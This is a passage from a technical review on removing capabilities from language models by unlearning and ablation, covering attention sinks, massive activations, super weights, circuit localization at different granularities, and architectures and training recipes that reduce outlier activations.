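They also zeroed the three super experts alone. Seven of the eight Qwen versions dropped to the score for giving no answer, and the version with 100 prompt vectors dropped to 0.409. With one additional prefix, the score barely changed, from 0.807 to 0.803. Training this prefix had reduced all three experts' largest outputs to below 1, from between 422 and 800 in the original model. But the prefix also raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 6.97 to 275, and two more training runs with the same settings kept all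 three super experts active.

Removing the two super experts from the other model, gpt-oss-20b, did little damage. With the original instruction, its score rose from 0.631 to 0.660, and the largest drop in any version was about 0.06. Each of its attention heads has a built-in way to attend to nothing, so the heads depend less on a sink token.

A developer removing a capability could make the same mistake and delete a super expert by pruning experts that are rarely active on the retain set. Relative-importance scoring should usually prevent this.

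### Changing attention sinks on purpose

Some safety methods deliberately change how much attention the sink receives. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, February 2026) uses one against harmful fine-tuning, in which a customer's training data includes examples that undo a model's safety training. It tries to prevent the model from learning harmful behavior, so it isn't a removal method, but it shows what happens when training changes sinks directly.

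For each head $h$, they measure the average attention $\alpha_h$ that other tokens give to the sink. They compare harmful prompts followed by harmful answers with harmful prompts followed by refusals:

$$d_h = \alpha_h(\text{harmful}) - \alpha_h(\text{refusal})$$

During fine-tuning, they add a penalty to the ordinary loss,

$$\frac{\lambda}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\max(0,\,d_h)$$

where $H$ is the set of all heads and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The penalty applies only to heads that attend more to the sink on harmful answers than on refusals.

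In one test, Llama3-8B-Instruct learned school mathematics from data in which 10% of the examples were harmful. Without a defence, 27.6% of its responses to new malicious requests were unsafe. The penalty reduced this to 8.9%, compared with 14.8% for the best other method. Accuracy in mathematics was 68.5% with the penalty and 64.7% without it. The penalty also made Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B much safer, although Gemma was better at mathematics with several of the other methods.

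More than 96% of heads had less sink attention on harmful answers than on refusals. Sinks can therefore change somewhat in nearly every head without the model collapsing. However, the comparison gives little evidence of how far total sink attention can fall, and mathematics was the only general ability tested.

It is less clear that these heads cause the harmful behavior. Under one rival defence, the number of heads with a positive $d_h$ rose only from 553 to 580 as the share of harmful training data rose from zero to 50%. Liu and colleagues also switched heads off, but they contradict themselves about the result. They write in a heading and a figure caption that disabling the positive heads reduces harm, but in a sentence in the same passage they write that it increases harm.

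Length could also explain part of the difference between the two sets, since refusals are often short. If attention were uniform, later tokens would give the first token an average of 14% of their attention in a 20-token text and 2.5% in a 200-token text.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. Raising $\lambda$ from 300 to 500 changed little in Llama but increased the share of unsafe responses in Qwen2.5-14B from 11.3% to 22.2%.

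### Why ordinary unlearning rarely looks like this

Gradient-based unlearning usually does much less damage than zeroing critical units. In *PreUnlearn*, for example, gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity about fivefold at worst, whereas zeroing 30 keystone channels in the same model raised it 200-fold.

Part of the reason may be that training changes large weights only slightly in proportion to their size. With the usual optimizers, 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 should move no weight by much more than 0.005. That is 25% of an ordinary weight of 0.02, but only 0.6% of the largest weights in OLMo-1B, which are around 0.83. The largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B varies by more than 0.6% from one text to the next.

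This protection disappears at higher learning rates. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only super weights, they took about 420 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, enough to move a weight by 0.042, about a fifth of the average size of the super weights they tracked. The actual changes were smaller on average, but the model's performance still fell to chance. They also report a change of only 0.15% under low-rank training, but they measured it at matching positions in the attention matrices. The super weights are in the MLPs, which that training did not change.

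Liu and colleagues also saw ordinary fine-tuning fail at a high learning rate. Raising the rate from 0.000005 to 0.00005 cut Llama3-8B-Instruct's accuracy in mathematics from 64.7% to 8.7%. Changes to the critical units might explain the drop, but so might excessive changes to the rest of the model. The same uncertainty applies to gradient ascent when it runs long enough to wreck a model.

Whether a method disturbs massive activations also depends partly on which layers it edits. These activations usually form early in the network, so a method that edits only later layers can't change the weights that create them, though it can still change how later layers use them. Sondej and Yang's CIR worked best when applied beyond the first few layers, and it spares the start-of-text token.

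### The missing measurement

No published study appears to measure how far unlearning changes massive activations, super weights or sink behavior, though a few come close. *SIEVE* (2026) compares attention maps in LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after unlearning and finds them very similar. This is encouraging because that model has two known super weights, but similar maps don't show whether the massive activations have changed. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) finds that a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL produces a signal 35 times the usual size at the edited layer, followed by spikes in attention. It studies what supports the edited answer and doesn't examine sinks.

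*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) compares weights before and after three methods of making a model less toxic, one of them a common unlearning method. The weight vectors of the 2,000 neurons most closely linked to toxicity kept almost exactly the same direction, while the neurons' activations changed more. But there is no particular reason to expect critical units among these neurons.

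*Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) has a more useful design, which compares the activations of the original and unlearned models on the same general text. The same comparison could focus on critical units and wouldn't need much text. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B, and the same nine weights produced the largest activation spikes every time. The full set of such weights stopped growing after about 100 passages.

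A researcher could unlearn the same material from Llama-3.1-8B with several methods and stop each one at the same rise in forget loss. At each stopping point, they would record the massive activations, the share of attention heads with a sink, the super weights and the outputs of the 30 keystone channels. They should also include a method known to severely damage the model, since a gentle method might leave these units unchanged only because it changes very little overall.

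These records would show whether the critical units had changed, but not whether the change did any harm. To find out, the researcher could run the original model on each retained text, copy its critical units' outputs into the unlearned model and measure the loss again. The share of the damage due to those units would be roughly

$$\frac{L_{\text{unlearned}} - L_{\text{restored}}}{L_{\text{unlearned}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

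where each $L$ is the average loss on the retain set. Suppose unlearning raises the loss from 2.50 to 2.70. If restoring the units lowers it to 2.69, they account for about 5% of the damage, and if it lowers it to 2.52, they account for 90%. Restoring an equal number of other units with similarly large outputs would show whether the critical ones are special.

The researcher should repeat the restoration on the forget set. If the hazardous answers also return, the method suppressed them partly by disturbing units that every task needs, and the knowledge is still in the model.

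## How the answer changes with the size of the part examined

The part examined can be anything from one weight to a whole MLP block, and the same model's components can look shared between tasks at one size and separable at another. Li and Subramani searched five models for the parts that matter to each of six tasks, once among attention heads and whole MLP blocks and once among individual MLP neurons. Zeroing the heads and blocks that mattered for one task hurt that task barely more than zeroing those that mattered for a different task. The difference was large when they zeroed neurons instead.

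### How to measure a circuit

A circuit is a small set of units that together produce a particular behavior. Li and Subramani's six tasks are adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, finding an object's color in a passage, answering easy and hard science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge), and naming the person who receives something (indirect object identification, or IOI). The models are from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and have at most 4 billion parameters.

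For each task they took 1,000 problems and paired each with an altered version that has a different answer. They scored every unit with EAP-IG, a variant of the attribution patching that Han and colleagues used, which averages the gradient over five points between the two inputs. The top 10% of units form the circuit $C_i$ for problem $i$, and the task's circuit $S$ contains every unit that appears in at least half of the $n$ individual circuits:

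$$S = \Big\{c : \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[c \in C_i] \ge 0.5\Big\}, \qquad \text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Reuse is the share of a typical problem's circuit made up of these recurring units. If three problems had the circuits {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, D}, only A would recur, so reuse would be 50%.

They then zeroed $S$ and tested the model on 200 new problems. Necessity is again the extra drop in accuracy compared with zeroing a matched random set. If accuracy is 100% at the start, 80% after zeroing the random set and 30% after zeroing $S$, necessity is (80 − 30)/100, or 0.5.

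A circuit can be necessary for one task simply because every task needs it. To check for this, Li and Subramani also zeroed each task's circuit while the model worked on the other five. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after zeroing the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap is

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Suppose the score on addition drops by 60 points when its own circuit is removed, and by 25 points on average when another task's circuit is removed, a gap of 35 points. A gap near zero means that the task depends on its own circuit no more than on other tasks' circuits.

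### Blocks and neurons

Li and Subramani ran everything twice, once with EAP-IG and once with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with a different signal passed backwards through the model. Their components are attention heads and whole MLP blocks.

| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
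| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Component circuits are stable across a task's problems but aren't specific to the task, while neuron circuits are specific to the task but vary across its problems. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, addition's component circuit has 57 members, and on average 26 of them are also in another task's circuit. Its neuron circuit has 916 members, and on average only 51 of them are also in another task's circuit. One MLP block can contain separate neurons for several tasks, so the block looks shared even when most of the important neurons in it aren't.

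Part of the contrast comes from how much of the model each circuit contains. The component circuit for addition in Llama-3.2-3B includes all 28 MLP blocks, so zeroing it switches off all 229,376 MLP neurons, whereas zeroing the neuron circuit switches off 0.4% of them. In Gemma 2 2B, the component circuit for addition is 24 of the 26 MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, so circuits this large could hardly be specific to any one task. They also leave too few blocks to draw a properly matched random control from.

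Circuit size also matters at the level of neurons. When Li and Subramani built the circuits from the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%, the EAP-IG gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. A fairer test would compare zeroing one whole block with zeroing the same number of neurons scattered across the model.

Other tasks can be harmed even when the gap is large. In Gemma 2 2B, zeroing another task's neuron circuit still reduced accuracy on addition, the color task and both sets of science questions by 26–31%. Han and colleagues found much less damage between domains, but they worked with far larger models and replaced only the top 0.1% of neurons.

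Other ways of ranking neurons can favor shared ones. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, ranked neurons in two image-and-text models by how much each neuron contributes to the right answer through the attention heads that matter for the task. Across four tasks, important neurons shared by several tasks ranked higher than those specific to one. A developer who removed neurons from the top of such a list might therefore remove general-purpose ones first.

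### Addition, IOI and the choice of method

Addition is the only task with clearly specific components. Li and Subramani split each pair of component circuits into a shared part and two exclusive parts, keeping only components that appeared in every problem's circuit. Zeroing the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For every other task, zeroing the shared part reduced accuracy the most, and zeroing the exclusive part reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself.

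IOI is an exception in the other direction, because zeroing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. The recurring neurons probably handle the sentence template, while the neurons that pick out the right name vary with the sentence, so a fixed list of recurring neurons would miss them. Zeroing also had little effect on the logic task, but some of the models were already close to guessing on it, so they had little accuracy to lose.

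The two scoring methods agree only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.36 between their rankings of components. For the same task in the same model, their circuits overlap by only 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons, using the measure Ji and colleagues applied to keystone sets. EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks overlap more, at 0.56, so changing the method changes the component circuit more than changing the task does.

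It is risky to read a circuit as a map of where a capability is. The broad contrast between components and neurons holds when the method changes, but RelP's component circuits had gaps of about 13 points in the two Gemma models and close to zero in the other three, and removing them did little more damage than removing random components.

### Learned features

Because of superposition, neurons may be the wrong units, so Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. Each autoencoder translates a vector $x$ from the residual stream into a list of features $a$ and back again:

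$$x = \text{decode}(a) + e$$

Each entry of $a$ is the strength of one feature, and $e$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Each of the 26 layers has its own autoencoder with 16,384 features, about 100 of which are active on a typical token. To ablate a feature, they set its entry in $a$ to zero and left $e$ unchanged.

The features behaved much like neurons. The average specificity gap was 28.3% of original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons, compared with −0.2% for components. Average reuse was somewhat higher for features (17.3%) than for neurons (9.4%), but most of the difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Component reuse in the same model was at least 91% on every task. The main advantage of features was that fewer were needed to do similar damage, with an average of 226 per circuit compared with 2,242 neurons.

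Examining features also clarified how the model performs IOI. Zeroing the 256 recurring features left accuracy at 100%, while zeroing each sentence's own top features made the correct name far less likely. The model therefore relies on identifiable features for this task, but they vary between sentences.

This evidence comes from one model and one family of autoencoders. The ablation also leaves intact any knowledge carried by the leftover $e$, which accounts for between 6% and 53% of the variance, depending on the layer.

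### What all six tasks share in Llama-3.2-3B

Li and Subramani found 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads) that appear in all six EAP-IG circuits of Llama-3.2-3B.

One head, in layer 4, is an attention sink. At the end of a prompt, it gives 76% of its attention to the start-of-text token and about 10% to the body of the prompt. This doesn't explain why it belongs to the shared set, since nearly every head in similar models has a sink. A head in layer 15 gives 74% of its attention to the body and focuses on the tokens the task is about, such as digits in addition and names in IOI. The third, in layer 9, divides its attention between the start token and the body, where it favors the answer labels of multiple-choice questions. These are plausible general-purpose functions, but the evidence comes from only 16 prompts per task and doesn't show how the heads use the information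 they attend to.

Li and Subramani didn't analyze the 14 MLP blocks, which are by far the larger part of the 17 shared components. Based on the model's dimensions, each block has about 75 million weights, so together they hold about a third of the model's weights. This shared part is much larger than the 30 keystone channels in Llama-3.1-8B. Freezing the 17 components during unlearning would prevent changes to half of the model's MLP blocks, including many neurons that serve only one task.

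### Whether better localization improves removal

If smaller units can be specific to a task, it seems natural to find the right ones and confine the removal to them. Three groups have tested this and disagree about how much it helps.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, first tested three existing localization methods. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct on questions about invented authors and then had each model unlearn a tenth of the questions. Each method chose the 10% of value vectors (the vectors that MLP neurons add to the residual stream when they are active) that seemed most relevant, and unlearning could change only those. Restricting unlearning to a random 10% gave a better balance of forgetting and retention than any of the three methods. On a scale where higher is better, random vectors scored 0.529 in Llama and the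 best localization method scored 0.525. In OLMo2 the scores were 0.582 and 0.542.

This might only mean that the methods looked in the wrong place, so Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew the right one:

1. They trained a model on the retained questions, with every weight free to change.
2. They chose a random 10% of the value vectors and taught the model the forget set by changing only those.
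3. They unlearned the forget set, changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

Knowing the right place made no significant difference with any of four unlearning methods in either model. Under one method, the Llama model scored 0.619 with the right vectors and 0.625 with the wrong ones. Lee and colleagues then trained the MLP outputs directly to match those of the model that had never been trained on the forget set. This worked about as well with the wrong vectors as with the right ones.

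Because the residual stream is additive, unlearning can cancel a vector's contribution to an answer without removing the fact stored in that vector. Suppose value vector A adds 3 units towards an answer targeted for unlearning. Unlearning can reduce A's contribution to zero, or train vector B to add −3 on the same question. Later layers receive the same total either way, but in the second case the fact is still stored in A. Lee and colleagues measured how easily the answers could be extracted from the unlearned model, but they didn't test whether retraining would bring them back.

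Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They trained three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to associate a few dozen athletes with the wrong sports. They changed only components found in one of two ways. The first, output tracing, selects components with a large effect on the final answer. The second selects the MLP layers that retrieve the fact, identified as the layers where a simple classifier quickly becomes able to read an athlete's sport from the activations. Both selections had the same number of parameters.

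Guo and colleagues then retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited using output tracing recovered up to 63% of the lost accuracy, while those edited in the retrieval layers recovered about 20%. Edits to the retrieval layers also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions. After edits based on output tracing, classifiers could still identify the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly.

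Their explanation is that output tracing tends to select the shared components that turn a retrieved fact into an answer. Changing those components blocks one way of producing the answer, but the model may produce it another way when the question format changes, and a little retraining can restore the first way. This fits Li and Subramani's finding that components with a large effect on one task often have a large effect on all the others.

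The retraining result comes from only one of Guo and colleagues' tasks. On the CounterFact facts, retraining recovered nothing, no matter which components they had edited. When they reassigned every athlete in a sport to golf, which is closer to removing a whole category of knowledge, most choices of components performed about equally well.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) examined individual weights. They trained two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on the personal details of 1,200 invented people in six groups. Each group's details could change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. They then applied unlearning to the details of people from three groups and tried to preserve those of people from the other three.

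Precision is the probability that a random weight from the forget groups' share shows more sign of unlearning than a random weight from elsewhere. A method that ignores location scores 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored only 0.515, although it suppressed the addresses very well. Gradient ascent with retain-set training scored 0.915 when it was restricted to changing the correct weights. Its forgetting was about as good as SimNPO's, and it did less damage to general performance.

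Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and prompted them 200 times about each forgotten person. The version with the correct weights leaked the fewest email addresses. Despite its poor precision, SimNPO leaked as few phone numbers and driver's licenses as that version, so precise localization can't be essential for lasting removal.

| | Lee and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
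|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Value vector | Mainly MLP layers | Single weight |
| Source of the location | Chosen before training | Found by analysis | Chosen before training |
| Same training loss at each location | Yes | Yes | No |
| Retraining attack | No | Yes | Yes |
| Benefit from the right location | None found | Clear for athletes, less so elsewhere | Clear for email addresses, mixed elsewhere |

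Considering the outcomes separately resolves much of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues showed that changes almost anywhere in a model can stop it from giving an answer, but some of those changes may be easier to reverse than others. Nobody has yet tested this directly by repeating their comparison of right and wrong vectors and then applying a retraining attack.

The LACUNA result is also weaker evidence for localization than it appears, because the version with the correct weights used a different training loss from the versions it was compared with. The experiment lacks a control that applies the same loss to an equal number of random weights. The design also makes retention easier, because information about the people to keep and the people to forget was stored in different weights. In Lee and colleagues' models, the retained questions had influenced every weight, including those that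 later stored the forget set.

Wybitul and colleagues distinguish between knowing where something is stored (localization) and knowing how much it shares with everything else (entanglement). Their unlearning methods received no information about where the models stored biology, but they still did less damage in the less entangled models.

### Choosing what to ablate

These training results don't apply directly to ablation. Training can change vectors that don't store a fact so that they cancel it, but zeroing random units can't do this, so someone who plans to delete units has to identify the right ones. Whole MLP blocks are poor targets because each contains thousands of neurons that serve different tasks. Individual neurons or features are better, especially those that help retrieve the knowledge rather than only state it.

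The developer should draw the list of candidate units from many varied examples and test it on new ones. If only a few units recur across examples, as with neurons in most of Li and Subramani's tasks, zeroing a fixed list may disable the common template and leave much of the capability intact. Because the scoring methods disagree so much, a high score is only a reason to test a unit. The test should compare the loss on the target from zeroing the candidates with the loss from zeroing an equal number of random units, and then try to retrain the capability.

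The retained tasks in that test should include those most similar to the target. Neuron circuits for most pairs of tasks overlapped by at most 0.19 in every model, but the circuits for easy and hard science questions overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56. Dangerous and ordinary virology are probably more like the two sets of science questions than like addition and IOI, so a large average specificity gap is weak evidence that neurons can separate them.

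## Whether high-magnitude units can be protected or designed out

Engineers who compress language models have worked around high-magnitude units for years. They can protect these units while rounding everything else, or train a model that has far fewer of them, usually with a loss of a few percent in speed. There is much less evidence on whether either approach makes it easier to remove one capability. Rounding can also undo unlearning if the method changes the weights too little.

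### Three ways to round around an outlier

Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits, and one very large value can make small ones round to zero. For example, with 8 bits and a shared scale, 0.2, −0.5 and 60 become 0, −0.47 and 60. With 4 bits, both small values round to zero. Storing 60 separately in the 8-bit case shrinks the gap between representable values from 0.47 to 0.0039, so the small values become 0.201 and −0.5.

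LLM.int8() stores the outlier coordinates separately, multiplies them in higher precision, multiplies the rest in 8 bits, and adds the results. Raman and colleagues note that this preserves accuracy, but that splitting each multiplication adds overhead and can become a bottleneck.

SmoothQuant instead moves scale from the activations into the weights. Dividing an activation by some factor and multiplying the weights that read it by the same factor leaves their product unchanged:

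$$Wx = (WS)(S^{-1}x)$$

Here $S$ is a diagonal matrix with one factor per coordinate. With a factor of 30, the activation of 60 becomes 2, and a weight of 0.02 that multiplies it becomes 0.6. *Training Transformers with 4-bit Integers* (2023) reports that SmoothQuant made 8-bit quantization work for a 175-billion-parameter model, but that such methods seldom succeed in 4-bit training.

QuaRot and later methods rotate the whole space so that no coordinate stands out. They often use a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same magnitude. With 4,096 coordinates, each entry is 1/64 or −1/64, so a value of 60 in one coordinate becomes about 0.94 or −0.94 in every coordinate. Rotation preserves a vector's length, so the vector for a token with a massive activation stays much longer than its neighbours, and the method works best if each token has its own scale.

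### What depends on the choice of axes

Before any rounding, a rotation can leave the model's function exactly as it was. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, which means that $Q^{\top}Q = I$ and that $Q$ preserves lengths. Replace every residual-stream vector $h$ with $Qh$. Leaving out the learned factors, normalization gives

$$\text{RMSNorm}(Qh) = \sqrt{D}\,\frac{Qh}{\lVert Qh\rVert} = Q\,\text{RMSNorm}(h)$$

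The learned factors are no obstacle, because the next matrix can absorb them, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues point out. Now replace every matrix $R$ that reads from the stream with $RQ^{\top}$, and every matrix $O$ that writes to it with $QO$. Each attention head and MLP then receives

$$(RQ^{\top})\,Q\,\text{RMSNorm}(h) = R\,\text{RMSNorm}(h)$$

which is the same input as before, and its output goes back into the stream in rotated form. If the token embeddings and the final output matrix change to match, the model makes identical predictions on every text.

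Rotating the values of an MLP's neurons before the nonlinear function and rotating them back afterward can change the result, because the function acts on each value separately. Suppose two neurons have the values 1 and −1, and the function replaces negative numbers with zero. Without rotation, the result is (1, 0). If a 45-degree rotation comes first, the values become (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Methods that smooth these values therefore have to rotate them after the nonlinear function, while the model is running, and Raman and colleagues list the extra computation as a drawback.

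The size of a large residual-stream coordinate, such as number 1415 in LLaMA2-7B, depends on the choice of axes. A copy of the model with a rotated residual stream would make the same predictions without any coordinate standing out. The direction that was coordinate 1415 would still exist in the copy and be just as critical, but zeroing the copy's coordinate 1415 would remove a different direction. Rotation leaves MLP neurons unchanged, but their size is also partly a convention, since doubling a neuron's row in $W_{\text{up}}$ and halving its column in $W_{\text{down}}$ doesn't change the model's output.

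Outliers line up with the axes, even though the choice of axes may seem arbitrary. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, attribute this to training. Adam, the usual optimizer, adjusts the step for each weight separately, and normalization learns a separate factor for each coordinate. Both therefore treat the existing axes differently from other directions.

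### Giving attention another way to do nothing

Several designs give a head with nothing useful to fetch an alternative to the first token.

Sun, Chen and colleagues tried to design out massive activations by giving each attention head in GPT-2 an extra learned key and value. This worked in GPT-2 but not in a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, where Owen and colleagues also found that it lowered average accuracy from 50.3% to 49.6%. In GPT-2, it consistently hurt performance on a test of commonsense reasoning. The original comparison did not show this because it measured only how well the models predicted text.

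OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a learned sink term. In its simplest form, this is one number $b$ in the denominator of the softmax:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

where $s_j$ is the score of token $j$. The term takes up attention just as a sink token would, but it has no value vector, so that share adds nothing to the output. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found neither attention sinks on real tokens nor massive activations in gpt-oss.

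Gated attention has the best evidence. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the attention output $Y$ by a gate computed from the current token's vector $X$:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta)$$

The function $\sigma$ returns numbers between 0 and 1, so a head can now output almost nothing wherever its attention goes. They compared several gates in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters:

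| Gate | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate for each coordinate of each head | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 98 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 286 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Applied to the values instead | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| The same for every input | 471 | 36.4% | 5.917 |

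The gate removes the sink only if it depends on the current token and differs between heads. Gating adds less than 2% to the running time, and the version with one number per head needs only 1.6 million extra parameters. Gating also improves the model more than adding a similar number of parameters elsewhere.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues got a similar result in their own 7-billion-parameter models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* failed to reproduce it, but its models had only about a million parameters.

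Some released models already use these designs. Qwen3-Next has gated attention, and its largest residual-stream activation was only 38.5 in tests by Qiu, Huang and colleagues. Kimi K3 has gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers and linear attention in the other 69. But the standard design is still common, and both Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3 have attention sinks and massive activations.

### Outliers that survive these designs

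Removing attention sinks and massive activations doesn't remove outlier features. In Qwen3-Next, coordinate 1572 is larger than all others on token after token, and gpt-oss has similar coordinates. Qiu, Huang and colleagues argue that such a coordinate controls the scale of the others, because normalization shrinks them when it grows. The coordinate itself has little effect on the next step, because normalization also multiplies it by a small learned factor. This factor was as low as 0.004 in one of their models, while most factors were close to 1.

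If they are right, suppressing outliers without a replacement should do harm, and it does. In a 2-billion-parameter model, capping residual-stream values at 100 made training diverge, and a cap of 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006. With gated attention, the model could be trained with a cap of 10, which raised the loss by 0.003. Clamping can also work in a method designed around it, such as the 4-bit training method in *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2025).

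Findings are less consistent on replacing normalization with a function that acts on each coordinate separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that this did not worsen perplexity, while Qiu, Huang and colleagues found that it raised the loss by 0.259, which makes perplexity about 30% higher. The learning rate may explain the difference. The model Qiu's group trained without normalization converged only at a rate of 0.0005, far below the 0.0043 of their standard model, whereas the standard rate for Sun's group was 0.0003. The replacement may therefore work only at low learning rates.

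Qiu, Huang and colleagues prefer to give the model a proper volume control, a small gate after each normalization step that they call GatedNorm. In the 2-billion-parameter model with gated attention, it cut the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly lowered the loss. It took about 2% of the parameters and added about 5% to the running time, or less than 3% in larger models. Their other design, PreAffine, multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor just before normalization, so the large numbers appear only inside that step. These are average benchmark scores for versions of a model with about 24 billion parameters:

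| Design | Original precision | 4-bit | 4-bit with SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention | 52.7 | 50.9 | 51.2 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 53.0 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 54.8 | 53.4 | 53.6 |

PreAffine made outliers less visible in the residual stream but worsened 4-bit performance. The model still depends on its outliers and has only moved them, so a search for large coordinates could miss them.

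### Changing the training recipe

The most thorough attempt to prevent outliers is the recipe by Park and colleagues, which replaces Adam with the Muon optimizer for everything except the embeddings. Muon takes the gradient matrix $G$, writes it as $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, and uses approximately $UV^{\top}$ as the update. If the axes are rotated, the update rotates with them, so it favors no coordinate. The recipe also gives normalization a single learned factor for the whole vector, and adds a learned matrix after the embeddings and another before the output to spread out any outliers that arise there.

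They measure outliers by excess kurtosis,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the activations and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. It is zero for a bell curve. For a vector with one value of 60 and 4,095 values of about 0.2 in magnitude, it is roughly 3,700. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and rounded weights, activations and stored attention keys and values to 4 bits:

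| Training | Excess kurtosis | Original perplexity | 4-bit perplexity | 4-bit perplexity with rotation in the MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 11.4 | About 80,000 | About 30,000 |
| Muon alone | 1,575 | 11.4 | About 10,000 | 15.8 |
| Full recipe | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.6 | 13.5 |

The full recipe prevented outliers without making the model worse, added about 2% to the training time and used a third less memory than standard training. It also worked over a trillion tokens of training. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) warns that the optimizer's effect still has to be separated from that of the other changes. The table partly does this by showing that Muon alone barely reduced the kurtosis. But it has no row for Adam with the other changes, so they might have produced much of the reduction without Muon.

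Attention sinks persisted in these models, which is further evidence that sinks can exist without outliers. An "outlier-free" model is therefore not necessarily "sink-free".

Other training methods also reduce outlier activations. *μnit Scaling* (2025) reports models with up to 13 billion parameters, trained in 8-bit precision, that have no outliers in the inputs to their attention and MLP steps. Owen and colleagues rescaled the weights of a 1-billion-parameter model during training to keep the weights' variance near a target. The largest activation fell from 1,416 to 235, and average accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.5%.

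A developer can weaken sinks in an existing model without retraining it. Shi and colleagues mask some of the coordinates that normalization amplifies most before each attention step, starting from the layer where massive activations emerge. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, this raised the MMLU score from 53.8% to 54.3%. The gain is small, but it shows that the model can tolerate weaker sinks. Shi and colleagues recommend weakening sinks moderately rather than removing them.

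### Possible rules for capability removal

Each remedy for rounding suggests a rule for unlearning: exempt the high-magnitude units from the update, rescale them first, or change the axes.

The simplest way to protect high-magnitude units is to exempt them from changes to the model, and researchers have tried versions of this. Sondej and Yang's CIR leaves out the start-of-text token. Aleksandrov and colleagues prevented a collapse by sparing super experts during pruning. *SIEVE* changes attention values and leaves the attention pattern largely alone. Exempting outlier coordinates would also freeze few weights. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model with six of them, it would freeze 6 of the 4,096 columns in each matrix that reads from the residual stream.

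Rescaling could reduce the interference between texts. A plain gradient update computed from an input $a$ changes the output for another input $b$ in proportion to $a\cdot b$. If the developer first divides coordinate $i$ by $s_i$ and multiplies the matching weights by $s_i$, the model's function stays the same, but the proportion becomes

$$\sum_i \frac{a_i b_i}{s_i^2}$$

If $a$ and $b$ share one coordinate of 60 and their other coordinates are unrelated, with magnitudes of 0.2, dividing the shared coordinate by 30 lowers the side effect on $b$ from about 96% to about 2% of the change to $a$. Freezing the weight column that multiplies the shared coordinate would lower the side effect to nearly zero. Rescaling would help less with Adam, which already adjusts the step for each weight.

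A rotation leaves the interference between two texts unchanged, at least under plain gradient descent, because $(Qa)\cdot(Qb) = a\cdot b$. Spreading an outlier over 4,096 coordinates therefore solves the rounding problem but does not reduce the collateral damage. New axes help only if the developer then treats some of them differently. CIR and RepSelect do this by removing or shrinking the strongest directions, which may or may not include the outliers.

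It is unclear how often outliers cause this interference, because the update depends on the vector after normalization, which can shrink them. With a learned factor of 0.004, a coordinate of 60 would reach the next matrix as about 0.25, no larger than many others. However, Raman and colleagues found large coordinates after normalization in LLaMA-7B. A developer should therefore measure the inputs to the matrices that unlearning will change, rather than rely on values in the residual stream.

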